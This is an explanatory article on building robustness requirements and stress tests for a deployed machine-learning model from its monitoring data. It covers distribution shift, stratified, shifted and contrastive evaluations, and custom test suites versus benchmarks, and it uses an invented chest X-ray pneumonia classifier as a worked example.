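# Building robustness and stress tests for one deployed machine-learning model from its monitoring data

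## Stress tests, distribution shift and monitoring data

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Its developers test it before release. Once it is in use, the organisation that runs it also records what the model received, what it returned and what users complained about. Engineers can use this record, called monitoring data, to build tests for the ways that particular model fails. They run these tests on the deployed model, meaning the specific version that is serving users, together with its surrounding software.

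### From training data to deployment

Developers usually split a collection of inputs paired with correct answers (labels) into three sets. They use the training set to fit the model's internal parameters, and the validation set to monitor progress and detect whether the model has only memorised its training examples. They use the test set, or held-out data, only after training, to measure performance on examples that were not used to develop the model. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) describes this division and advises against going back to the test set during development, because repeated use makes the performance estimate unrealistic.

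D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, treat a good held-out result as a contract that covers only the model's aggregate performance on future data from the same distribution, that is, data in which each kind of input and answer turns up as often as it did in training. The contract no longer applies when the distribution changes, as it often does in deployment. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, describe a model that matched certified ophthalmologists at diagnosing diabetic eye disease during development. In a field study in Thailand, it could not grade many of the photographs because clinics had taken them in poor light.

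An invented example makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Model A, an invented classifier, marks chest X-rays as showing pneumonia or not, and an error is any image on which its answer differs from the eventual diagnosis. It reads 10,000 images a week. Of these, 4% come from portable scanners, the wheeled machines that staff take to the bedsides of patients too ill to move. Model A is wrong on 20% of the portable images and on 5% of the rest, so its overall error rate is

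0.04 × 20% + 0.96 × 5% = 0.8% + 4.8% = 5.6%.

In a week, the model makes 80 errors on 400 portable images and 480 on the other 9,600. If the developers' test set contained no portable images, it would have given an error rate of 5%, and the rise to 5.6% overall is easy to put down to chance. But for a patient imaged with a portable scanner, the risk of a wrong reading is 20%, four times the rate on the test set. The rates in this example are assumed, and a real hospital would have to estimate them.

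### Three kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was built or tested on and the data it meets in use. Write X for the input and Y for the correct answer. The joint distribution of the two factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X) = P(X | Y) P(Y),

where P(Y | X) is the probability of each answer given the input. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) sorts shifts by which factor moves and which stays put.

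- **Covariate shift** is a change in the inputs: P(X) moves and P(Y | X) does not. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) has a classifier that learned cats and dogs from photographs and then meets cartoons of them.
- **Label shift** is a change in how frequent the answers are: P(Y) moves and P(X | Y) does not. Pneumonia becomes commoner in winter, while each case looks on film as it did before.
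- **Concept drift** is a change in the relation between input and answer: P(Y | X) moves and P(X) does not. A company changes its refund policy, and its customer-service assistant is now wrong about a question that customers ask exactly as often as before.

The literature uses these terms less consistently than this list does. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) defines label shift, called prevalence shift in medicine, as a change in P(Y) with P(Y | X) preserved. The more usual convention preserves P(X | Y), so P(Y | X) changes with prevalence. Suppose a certain shadow is nine times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. In a hospital where 10% of patients have pneumonia, a patient whose image shows that shadow has a 50% chance of having the disease. In a hospital where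 2% have it, Bayes' rule gives about 16% for the same image. A confidence score that was accurate in the first hospital is therefore much too high in the second, although pneumonia looks the same in both.

The right repair also depends on the type of shift. Roschewitz and colleagues note that lightly recalibrating the model's outputs can often deal with a change in prevalence, but may do serious damage if the real cause was a new scanner. The two are difficult to tell apart because a change in image characteristics can move the model's outputs much as a change in disease frequency would.

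In real deployments, several shifts tend to occur at once. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, 36 of the 78 test cases from Duke University were malignant, compared with 27 of 103 from Emory University and 447 of 449 in the iCAD dataset. Emory's patients were also younger than Duke's, and iCAD's were older. All the models in the study performed worse when moved between institutions, but it is hard to say how much each difference contributed because they occurred together.

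Model A's portable scanners fit a fourth pattern, which *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists as sub-population shift. In this pattern, the data consist of several groups whose shares change while the data within each group stay the same. If an outbreak pushed portable images from 4% to 20% of the total, model A's error rate would rise to 0.20 × 20% + 0.80 × 5% = 8%, even though its error rates on portable images (20%) and other images (5%) would not change. A describable subset of the data, such as the images from one type of scanner, is called a slice.

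Sometimes the model itself causes the shift. Freiesleben and Grote imagine a COVID-19 classifier that informs triage, which leads patients who distrust algorithms to avoid the hospital. The model then receives images from a different population than the one it was built for. They also discuss attackers who deliberately alter inputs to cause errors. In both cases, deploying the model changes the data, so no test set collected beforehand could have fully captured the shift.

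### Robustness

Freiesleben and Grote argue that a claim of robustness needs to specify four things: a target that should stay stable, a modifier that changes, a domain that limits how far the modifier may change, and a tolerance for how much the target may move. The target is robust if it moves by no more than the tolerance for every change within the domain. For a deployed model, the target is normally a measure of performance, so robustness means that a stated measure stays within a stated tolerance under stated changes in conditions.

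Whether model A counts as robust depends on the change considered and the tolerance allowed. Suppose its overall error rate may rise by at most one percentage point. If the portable share grows from 4% to 10%, the error rate rises from 5.6% to 6.5%, and the model is robust. If the share grows to 20%, the error rate rises by 2.4 points, and the model is not robust. If the change is instead that a given patient's image comes from a portable scanner rather than a fixed one, the gap is 15 points. The right tolerance depends on the stakes. Freiesleben and Grote contrast a clinical support tool, which should have a small tolerance, with a filter for emails from fraudulent academic publishers, which can have a larger one.

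*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) notes that under concept drift, no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and labels. In the extreme case, if every input stays the same but the two labels are swapped, a model that was always right becomes always wrong. The only remedy is new labelled examples from after the change, which is one reason the data a running system records matters.

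### Three kinds of stress test

A stress test evaluates a model under conditions that are harder than, or different from, those in its ordinary test data. D'Amour and colleagues tie stress tests to their notion of a contract, a statement of how the model ought to behave. The test uses inputs designed so that the results could show that the model breaks the contract. They distinguish three forms of stress test.

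A stratified evaluation splits an existing test set by some feature and compares the model's results across the groups. For model A, it would compare the 20% error rate on portable images with the 5% rate on the others. This takes little effort because the data already exist, but small groups give imprecise error estimates. A random test set of 500 images would hold about 20 portable ones, and model A would be expected to get about four of those wrong.

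A shifted evaluation measures average performance on a new dataset that differs from the training data in a specific way. Testers can create the difference artificially, for instance by adding noise to images, or collect new data with another instrument. For model A, the dataset might be 1,000 images from portable scanners alone, or a set of fixed-scanner images with added blur. The artificial version costs far less, but added blur may not resemble what a portable scanner does to an image.

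A contrastive evaluation uses matched sets, each made up of one input and versions of it that differ in a known respect. Testers check whether the output changes when it should not. Freiesleben and Grote mention a pneumonia model that relied on hooks at the edges of X-ray images. To check whether model A relies on similar marks, a tester could erase those at the border of an image and run the model on both versions. The patient's lungs are the same in each, so something is wrong if the answer changes. The test does not require the true diagnosis, and it can reveal a fault that an average hides.

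Stress tests add information beyond held-out scores. D'Amour and colleagues found that models with nearly identical held-out scores can behave quite differently under stress, even when only the random seed used in training differed. *Towards Systematic Evaluation in Machine Learning through Automated Stress Test Creation*, a workshop paper based on many generated stress tests, reports, however, that different choices in test design led to different conclusions.

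### What monitoring data contains

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, counts as monitoring any measurement of a system after it is at least partly in operation. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 136 works to describe a basic arrangement in which a monitor captures the model's inputs and predictions and computes metrics from them. The data available to capture depends on the system. A language-model agent, in which software lets a language model take actions such as running commands or sending email, leaves a longer and messier record than a classifier does.

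| | Classifier such as model A | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Image, scanner type, site, date | User's messages, standing instructions, retrieved documents |
| Output | Label and confidence score | Replies, commands issued to other software, and their results |
| Intervention | Radiologist's correction | Human approvals and refusals, actions that a filter blocked |
| Later evidence | Confirmed diagnosis | Ratings, repeated requests, edits to the agent's work |
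| Trouble | Complaints, incident reports | Complaints, incident reports |

For an agent these pieces often sit in separate systems, and Rao and colleagues list fragmented logging as a barrier in its own right.

The most serious gap in monitoring data is usually the lack of true labels. *Concept Drift and Covariate Shift Detection Ensemble with Lagged Labels* (2020) treats production data as a stream whose labels arrive late, and for many systems labels are expensive or never arrive. Medicine is poorly prepared for this problem. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. Teams without labels monitor changes in the model's inputs or outputs instead, but these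 proxies cannot detect pure concept drift. Under such drift, the input distribution stays the same, so a fixed model's output distribution does too, even as the error rate rises.

Labels that do arrive may also come from an unrepresentative set of cases. If the hospital orders follow-up scans mainly for patients whom model A flags, it will learn much more about false alarms than about missed pneumonia.

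User feedback is biased in a similar way. A participant in the workshops behind the report by Rao and colleagues expected users to ignore automatic pop-up surveys, or to answer only when unhappy. Yet teams rely heavily on feedback. *Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems* (Abdelkader, Abdelrazek and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 30 practitioners, of whom 19 said they learn about model problems from user feedback and 16 from monitoring tools. The most common production problem in the survey, also with 19 mentions, was silent failure, where the model returns a wrong answer with no sign of error. The sample is small and not random, but the two results together are concerning because users can only report errors they notice.

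Blocked actions leave a different gap in the data. When a filter stops an agent from deleting a folder, the log records the attempt and the block but not what would have followed, so nobody can tell from the log alone whether the filter prevented a disaster or interrupted a legitimate clean-up. Knowing the user's purpose would often settle this, but Rao and colleagues report that usage logs do not reliably reveal it.

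Monitoring data can omit conditions that affect a model's performance. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, a simulation study, found that performance dropped considerably on poorer images and on patients with co-morbidities, and hospitals may not routinely record either attribute. If nobody had stored the scanner type with model A's images, the 20% error rate would still exist but would be much harder to find.

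Even with these gaps, monitoring data can drive a repeating cycle of testing, and Rao and colleagues describe findings from deployment as an input to tests before the next release. For model A, the cycle might start when staff notice in the record that radiologists' corrections cluster on bedside images. They name the failure mode, which is a recurring kind of error and the condition under which it occurs. Here, it is too many wrong readings on images from portable scanners. Engineers then write tests for it, perhaps using a set of portable images with confirmed diagnoses and some matched pairs with and without added blur. The next version must pass those tests before it reaches patients. Once it is running, the team compares its error rate on real portable images with the rate they expected from the tests. If the two differ, they go back to the record to find out why.

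## How custom tests differ from generic benchmarks

A generic benchmark is a fixed test set, usually public, that many developers use to compare models. ImageNet, for example, measures how often a model correctly names the object in a photograph. A custom test suite takes its cases from one deployment, or from conditions likely to arise in it, and its results inform decisions about that deployment.

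| | Generic benchmark | Custom suite |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Compare many models on a common task | Decide whether a model is fit for one use |
| Source of cases | Public or specially collected data | Monitoring data, incidents, expected conditions |
| Meaning of a score | Performance on the benchmark's own mix of cases | Performance under conditions that matter in this deployment |
| Comparability | Any model tested under the same protocol | Only models that the team runs itself |
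| Who can check it | Anyone who can obtain the data | Often only the team, because the cases contain private records |
| Cost | Spread over everyone who uses it | One organisation pays for collection and labelling |
| How it goes out of date | Its answers leak into training data, or most models reach the top score | Users, equipment or the product change |

Custom tests and generic benchmarks can both be difficult. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) lists several shared benchmarks with demanding conditions, including WILDS and ImageNet-C. WILDS is a group of ten real-world datasets, including satellite images and tissue slides, and ImageNet-C is a set of corrupted ImageNet photographs. But neither contains a particular hospital's mix of scanners or measures how much harm each kind of error does there.

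### A choice between two models

Suppose a vendor offers the hospital a replacement for model A. Model B, also invented, is wrong on 8% of portable images and 6% of the rest, while A is wrong on 20% and 5%. On a benchmark with no portable images, A has the lower error rate, 5% against 6%. A also does better on the hospital's present traffic, of which 4% is portable. Its error rate there is 5.6%, as before, and B's is

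0.04 × 8% + 0.96 × 6% = 6.1%.

If portable images rise to 30% of the total, the order reverses:

A: 0.30 × 20% + 0.70 × 5% = 9.5%

B: 0.30 × 8% + 0.70 × 6% = 6.6%

The models tie when the portable share p satisfies 5 + 15p = 6 + 2p, so p = 1/13, or about 7.7%. Opening another intensive-care ward could raise a hospital's portable share above that level with no change to the model.

The ranking of A and B can also reverse even if traffic stays the same. A wrong reading probably does more harm to the very ill patients who get portable images. If an error on a portable image counts as k errors on any other image, A's weighted error total per 100 images is 0.8k + 4.8 and B's is 0.32k + 5.76, so B is better once k exceeds 2. The value of k cannot come from a benchmark, because it depends on what happens to patients in this hospital after a wrong reading.

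### The case for custom tests

One reason to build custom tests is that models with equal benchmark scores can fail differently. D'Amour and colleagues tested this in 2020 by training 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, a number that fixes arbitrary choices such as the model's starting values. Their accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary ImageNet photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

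A copy's accuracy on ordinary images barely predicted its accuracy on corrupted ones, and the confidence interval for every such correlation included zero. Accuracy under one corruption was also a poor guide to accuracy under another. The spread in accuracy among copies varied considerably by corruption, with a standard deviation of only 0.3 points when brightness was changed. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs showing familiar objects in unusual settings, the copies' overall accuracies were fairly close, but any two copies gave different answers on about half the images, compared with about a quarter of ImageNet photographs of the same kinds of object.

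More training data did not remove the problem. D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with 30 copies of a larger model, pretrained on a much bigger image collection before its ImageNet training. These copies averaged 86.2% accuracy on ordinary images, again within about 0.1 points of one another, but their accuracy on images with altered contrast had a standard deviation of 1.9 points.

The medical results are closer to model A's situation. Ten copies of a model for diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a camera type absent from training than on the ordinary test set. Two of the copies had similarly reliable confidence scores on every familiar camera type, but the reliability of their scores clearly differed on the new one. In a parallel experiment on skin conditions, accuracy within some skin types varied between copies, but sampling noise could explain most of that variation,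 and D'Amour and colleagues treated the result as exploratory.

Underspecification occurs when many different rules fit the training data equally well and the held-out score cannot distinguish between them. It differs from a fault that the training data reward. One skin-lesion classifier, for example, relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. If a team retrained that classifier on the same images, it would probably learn to use the ink again. With underspecification, each retraining can produce different weaknesses, so a stress test that last quarter's version passed is weak evidence about a retrained version, even if the team changed nothing else.

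The argument's other premise is that deployments differ in their inputs and in the consequences of their errors. For example, the breast-imaging datasets described earlier have very different shares of malignant cases. A public collection of chat conversations may likewise differ from the requests that one company's assistant receives. The consequences of errors also differ, so the value of k is different in a hospital where a radiologist rereads every image than in one where nobody does.

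If both premises hold, a benchmark score is not enough to tell whether a model suits a particular use. Two models with the same score may not be equally suitable for a hospital, and one model may suit one hospital and not another. How much this matters depends on how far models with similar scores diverge under real shifts, and there is substantial evidence that they often diverge very little.

### Evidence that general scores transfer

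*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared accuracy on familiar and shifted data for more than 3,000 trained models, from simple nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks. For each pair of datasets, the researchers trained models on the first, tested them on both, and plotted one accuracy against the other. They rescaled each axis with the probit function (Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%.

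The points fell very close to a straight line. R², the share of the variation in one accuracy that the line accounts for, was 0.996 for 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNet-V2, a new test set whose makers closely followed the original collection process. It was 0.984 for 162 models that classified satellite images from later years than their training data. Changing a model's settings, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but did not shift the line. Most models lost accuracy on the new data, but the models' ranking stayed nearly the same.

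Miller and colleagues also offer a simplified theory of why this happens. Two classes of data form two clouds of points in a space with many dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and the spread within each by γ, and it also pushes them in a random direction. In such a space, a random direction barely overlaps with the one that any particular model uses to separate the classes, so the push has little effect and

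Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy).

With α/γ = 0.7, a model that scores 95% on familiar data falls to about 87.5%, and one that scores 90% to about 81.5%, so the first model still scores higher. If real deployments worked this way, the hospital could expect the top scorer on a well-made benchmark to be the best choice for its own patients, and building a custom suite to choose between models would be mostly a waste of money.

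These results are compatible with those of D'Amour and colleagues, partly because the studies compared different ranges of models. A line can fit models of widely varying accuracy almost perfectly and still be little help in ranking 50 models that tie on the benchmark. A hospital choosing between A and B, which are one point apart on the benchmark, has a problem closer to ranking tied models. The studies also used different shifts, since ImageNet-V2 closely imitates the original data and heavy pixelation does not.

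### Where the correlation breaks

Miller and colleagues reported several exceptions themselves. The most relevant is Camelyon17, a tumour-detection dataset of breast-tissue images from several hospitals. Among models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95%. The variation remained after averaging each model over ten training runs. This case, a medical classifier applied to images made with different equipment, is very close to model A's, so the hospital should probably give it more weight than the near-perfect line for ImageNet-V2.

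Another exception that fits the theory came from adding uniform random noise to small photographs, which lowered R² to 0.44. R² rose to 0.93 when the researchers gave the noise the same statistical structure as the photographs. In a set of wildlife photographs, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained from scratch.

*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) later showed that higher accuracy on familiar data sometimes goes with lower accuracy on shifted data. In those cases, a team that selects models by their accuracy on familiar data will discard the ones that perform best on shifted data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to cause this reversal.

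Research from 2025 questions whether the benchmarks contain the right shifts. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) concerns spurious correlations, in which a feature goes with the right answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. It argues that models' accuracies on the original and shifted data correlate because the test sets leave out the harmful changes in these features. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) challenges the assumption that tests of question-answering models on shifted data reflect failures in deployment, and compares the results of such tests with failure modes documented in earlier research.

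An experiment on chest X-rays suggests that averaging can also hide the problem. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models on images from four collections and tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth. Across all the test images, the correlation between the models' accuracy on familiar collections and their accuracy on the new one was 0.86. The researchers then searched for the subset of test images with the lowest correlation and found 55,000 images, about three quarters of the total, on which it was −0.60. The overall correlation can still be positive because the gains that better models make on the remaining quarter outweigh their losses on the subset.

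This finding does not show how often a hospital would meet a negative correlation by accident, because the search was designed to find one. Salaudeen and colleagues did guard against some trivial explanations. They chose the subset with one group of models and tested it with another, and random subsets of the same data kept the positive correlation. In a benchmark of drawings and photographs, however, the largest comparable subset was only 6% of the test images. The X-ray subset is also hard to describe in medical terms. One group of lung-lining conditions appeared in 68% of it and in 61% of the full set, which is too small a difference to give the hospital a usable rule. Salaudeen and colleagues also softened their claim, from writing in the preprint that the positive correlation is "often" an artifact of aggregation to writing in the published abstract that it "can be" one.

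*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) reports a smaller experiment on text, with a clearer condition. It compares ordinary training with invariant risk minimisation, a method intended to discourage shortcuts. In the training data, a cue based on actors was correlated with the correct label.

| Test condition | Ordinary training | Invariant risk minimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Cue absent | 75.9% | 71.6% |
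| Cue agrees with the label | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| Cue contradicts the label | 57.4% | 67.1% |

A simple average of the three conditions gives 73.4% for ordinary training and 70.4% for the alternative. The alternative is still the better choice for a team whose users often send text in which the cue misleads, because it scores almost ten points higher on such text.

Software that predicts a model's accuracy on new, unlabelled data can't always replace labelling a team's own cases. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of such methods, reports that current ones fail when the data contain subgroups with strong spurious correlations. A general score is also least reliable under these conditions.

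### A generic improvement to a language-model application

Teams using language models often change the prompt, the written instructions sent with each request, and leave the model alone. In the January 2026 version of *When "Better" Prompts Hurt*, Commey (2026) tested whether general-purpose advice improves particular applications. He replaced task-specific prompts for Llama 3 8B, a small open model, with a generic "improved" template. The pass rate fell from 100% to 90% on extracting structured data (20 cases) and from 93.3% to 80% on answering from supplied documents (15 cases), but rose from 53.3% to 66.7% on following instructions (15 cases). Each change amounts to two cases.

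A revised version used 30 cases per task, five prompts, and a second small model, Qwen 2.5 7B. The table gives the number of cases passed with three of the prompts.

| Task and model | Task-specific prompt | Generic rules added | Full generic prompt added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction, Llama | 0 | 2 | 28 |
| Extraction, Qwen | 4 | 22 | 30 |
| Document answers, Llama | 19 | 22 | 16 |
| Document answers, Qwen | 26 | 9 | 16 |
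| Instructions, Llama | 20 | 20 | 24 |
| Instructions, Qwen | 20 | 17 | 19 |

The clearest harm was to Qwen's document answers, which fell from 26 passes to 9 with the generic rules. The 95% confidence intervals for the pass rates, 70–95% and 17–48%, do not overlap. With the full prompt, document answers fell from 26 passes to 16, but a combined score would have hidden this because Qwen's total over all three tasks rose from 50 passes out of 90 to 65. A company that used Qwen only to answer questions from its own documents would have made its product worse by choosing the prompt with the higher total.

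Commey acknowledges most of the study's limits. He wrote the prompts, cases and checks himself, generated many of the cases from templates, and ran each case once per prompt. The document test checked for citation markers and expected words, not whether the cited source supported the answer.

### Comparability and independence

The extraction results reversed between the two versions. With the task-specific prompt, Llama passed every case in January and none in the revision. The revision accepted a response only if all of it was valid JSON, a strict data format, and Llama often added explanations or formatting. The cases and software may also have differed, so the strict rule may not explain the whole change. A custom score can depend heavily on one team's choices, and outsiders cannot detect this from the score alone.

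Shared benchmarks are valuable because they fix those choices for everyone. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) examined training methods meant to help models cope with unfamiliar data. Earlier papers had used different datasets, model designs and selection rules, so their reported gains were hard to compare. The paper introduced DomainBed, a common test with seven datasets and nine baseline methods, and found that ordinary training, done carefully, matched the best results. Private suites could not have shown this, because each research group would have had its own cases and rules.

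A hospital faces the same difficulty when its vendors each quote an error rate from their own tests. One vendor's rate may be 4% and another's 6% only because the first vendor tested on easier images. The hospital can compare the models fairly by running them all on the same frozen set of its own cases, with the same grading rule. Making the test independent is harder, because a team that selects the cases, writes the rule and sets the pass mark for its own model can favour that model without intending to, and privacy law may prevent outsiders from repeating the test. Having someone outside the development team choose and hold the cases removes part of that problem.

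Cost also limits how far custom tests can replace generic benchmarks. Commey notes that organisations duplicate one another's work when each builds a suite from scratch. The hospital could save money by using public benchmarks to shortlist models, since the correlation that Miller and colleagues found is most useful when models' scores are far apart. It could then spend its labelling budget on comparing the few finalists, because a one-point difference on a benchmark is weak evidence of which model will make fewer errors on portable images.

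## Specifying what the model must withstand

Suppose engineers add blur to 1,000 fixed-scanner X-rays, and the error rate of model A, the invented pneumonia classifier, rises from 5% to 7%. One engineer calls this a pass because the model still reads 93% of the images correctly, but a radiologist calls it a failure because 20 more patients would get a wrong reading. They can't settle the disagreement because nobody decided beforehand how much blur the model should tolerate or how many extra errors were acceptable.

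A robustness requirement defines in advance what counts as a failure by setting a condition, a protected measure and a limit. For example, on images with up to a stated amount of blur (condition), the error rate (measure) must not exceed 6% (limit). In Freiesleben and Grote's terms, the condition combines the modifier and the domain, the measure is the target, and the limit is the tolerance. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) recommends attaching such conditions to every performance requirement, so that performance and robustness requirements are not kept in separate lists.

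Each part has to be specific. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) points out that "robust to dissimilar inputs" is too vague to test, since a model may cope with varied inputs from its own field and fail completely on those from another. The choice of measure depends on which errors matter. A filter that picks videos for children should let through very few harmful ones, even if it also rejects many harmless ones. A shop that wants to catch most shoplifters may accept more false alerts.

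Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, add that a robustness claim must identify the system or component it covers. They advise auditors to choose tests that fit the claim, rather than start from whatever test is available. The scope should also list assumptions and justified exclusions. They drew 43 audit requirements from 74 studies and asked 128 practitioners to rate them, and 81% of the ratings expressed agreement. Two respondents prompted a 44th, on components that other organisations supply. That requirement matters to a company whose assistant runs on another firm's language model, because a change to the model can alter the assistant's behaviour. The survey is modest evidence, since about four in five respondents had at most three years' experience assessing robustness, and nobody has yet evaluated the requirements in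 real audits.

### Specifications built from priorities

Many developers of medical AI report little or no robustness testing. In *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025) examined over 50 biomedical foundation models, large models usable for many medical tasks. They found no robustness assessment for 31.4%. The most common evidence was consistent performance across several datasets, reported for 33.3%. Only 9.8% had results on data from external sites, 5.9% on shifted data and 3.9% on synthetic data, and some models had more than one kind of test. If the total was 51 models, which fits the percentages, developers had tested only three on shifted data.

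Consistent results across datasets are weak evidence because developers generally do not know how the datasets relate to one another. For instance, if all of them came from fixed scanners, none would reveal model A's weakness on portable images.

Xian and colleagues contrast two ways of choosing test inputs. A distance-bounded test looks for harmful changes within a set limit, such as the number of characters edited in a text or the Euclidean distance between two images (the square root of the summed squared pixel differences). Such tests can support statistical guarantees, but their inputs may not resemble anything that occurs in use. A priority-based test starts from changes expected in deployment, such as typing errors or common scanner artefacts. The two kinds of test overlap, because many typing errors are also small edits.

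Distance is also a poor guide to whether the right answer has changed. In an X-ray of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, brightening every pixel by 5 grey levels moves the image a distance of 5,000 without changing the diagnosis. Painting out a 40-by-40-pixel shadow by changing each of its pixels by 50 levels moves the image only 2,000, but may remove the only sign of pneumonia. Distance-bounded tests are still worth running where attackers can alter inputs, because attackers also search for small changes that do damage.

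Xian and colleagues call the set of priorities for a task its robustness specification. They wrote two as examples, one for a chatbot that helps patients request over-the-counter medicines and one for an assistant that drafts reports from MRI scans.

| | Pharmacy chatbot | MRI report assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Length of use | Up to 12 turns of conversation | Up to 15 turns, comparing up to five images |
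| Variation in input | Paraphrases and typos | Paraphrases and typos; scanners from the top four vendors; changes in acquisition mode, contrast, cropping and resolution |
| Missing or poor input | Incomplete patient information (may refuse) | Common imaging artefacts (may refuse if quality is too low) |
| Specialist knowledge | Vocabulary and major products, drug combinations, doses, interactions, patient history | Vocabulary, major organs, spatial relations in the body, order in which signs of disease appear |
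| Practical limits | Stock and provider preference | None listed |
| Outside its role | Prescription drugs (must refuse), non-existent drugs, off-topic requests | Non-MRI images, off-topic requests |

These lists cover the conditions well but omit most of the measures and limits. Xian and colleagues expect each item to convert into a few quantitative tests, which the pharmacy would have to write. For typos, it might require the chatbot to recommend the same medicine and dose as it does for the correctly spelled request in at least 99 of 100 misspelled ones. The permitted refusals are useful because they define acceptable behaviour when the system cannot do its job. However, the article is a proposal and does not test whether products with such specifications fail less often.

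### Requirements without an exact answer

A team can write a requirement even when nobody knows the exact right output. The standard forms for such requirements come from CheckList, a method for testing language software. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu et al., 2020) adapted it from software engineering, and *Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak et al., 2025) still discusses it among approaches to testing language models.

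A minimum functionality test uses simple inputs for which the tester knows the acceptable answer or answers. For example, a program that rates the sentiment of sentences should rate "The food is not poor" as positive or neutral, not negative.

An invariance test is a form of the contrastive evaluation described earlier. The tester makes an irrelevant change to the input, and the output must stay the same. If a customer's tweet to an airline mentions Denver instead of San Jose, its sentiment rating should not change. A directional expectation test changes something relevant and limits which way the output may move. If the tester adds "You are lame" to a tweet, the rating must not become more positive. In both tests the tester compares two outputs, so nobody has to decide how negative the original tweet was.

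Ribeiro and colleagues ran such tests on three commercial sentiment services in November 2019. The table gives the share of cases each service failed.

| Test | Form | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A negated negative is positive or neutral | Minimum functionality | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% |
| A change of place name does not matter | Invariance | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| An added insult does not raise the rating | Directional expectation | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% |

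The last two forms included a tolerance. An invariance case failed only if the predicted label changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1, and this directional case failed only if the rating rose by more than 0.1. A full requirement also needs a limit on the share of cases that may fail.

All three forms of test apply to model A. Erasing border marks is an invariance test. A minimum functionality test would require the model to label textbook cases of pneumonia as pneumonia. In a directional test, a radiologist digitally adds a typical pneumonia shadow to a clear lung, and the model's pneumonia score must not fall. The directional test depends on that expectation being correct, and it may not be if the shadow is badly drawn, since it might then look more like a tumour.

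*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) uses human eyesight to decide how severe a condition the model must withstand. About 2,000 people took part in experiments on recognising cars in images altered in eight ways, including blur, frost and changes in brightness. The researchers used the results to estimate how much visible change people tolerate, and wrote two kinds of requirement for that range. Correctness-preservation requires accuracy on altered images to be at least as high as on the originals, so checking it requires true labels. Prediction-preservation can be checked without them because it requires only that the model give the same label before and after the change. For frost, correctness-preservation applied up to 0.84 on the paper's scale of visual change, where 0 means no visible loss of quality, and prediction-preservation applied up to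 0.91.

A hospital could use this method with radiologists as the participants. The hospital would need both kinds of requirement, because a classifier that gives every image the same label passes every prediction-preservation test.

### Revising the list from monitoring data

The first specification is partly guesswork, and monitoring data show which conditions deserve more attention. Owotogbe and colleagues would prioritize problems that have serious or repeated consequences or affect more users. In failure mode and effects analysis, a method much older than machine learning, engineers also consider the chance that a failure goes unnoticed. This matters because silent failure was the most common production problem in the survey by Abdelkader and colleagues.

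An invented ranking for model A shows the difference it makes. Severity runs from 1 to 5, as on the scale Ribeiro and colleagues gave their testers, where 1 meant no bug and 5 meant that no model with the bug should be in production.

| Condition | Wrong readings a week | Severity | Share unnoticed | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portable scanner | 80 | 4 | 30% | 96 |
| Fixed-scanner image upside down | 50 | 3 | 5% | 7.5 |
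| Fixed-scanner image faint after a software update | 10 | 4 | 90% | 36 |

Upside-down images cause five times as many errors as faint ones, but radiologists spot upside-down images at once. Faint images can pass for healthy lungs, so they move up to second place. The hospital cannot use complaints to estimate the share of errors that go unnoticed, and would have to reread a random sample of images that nobody had questioned. Severity scores are ranks rather than quantities, so multiplying by them gives only a rough guide to priority. A condition with severity 5 should go to the top of the list however rare it is.

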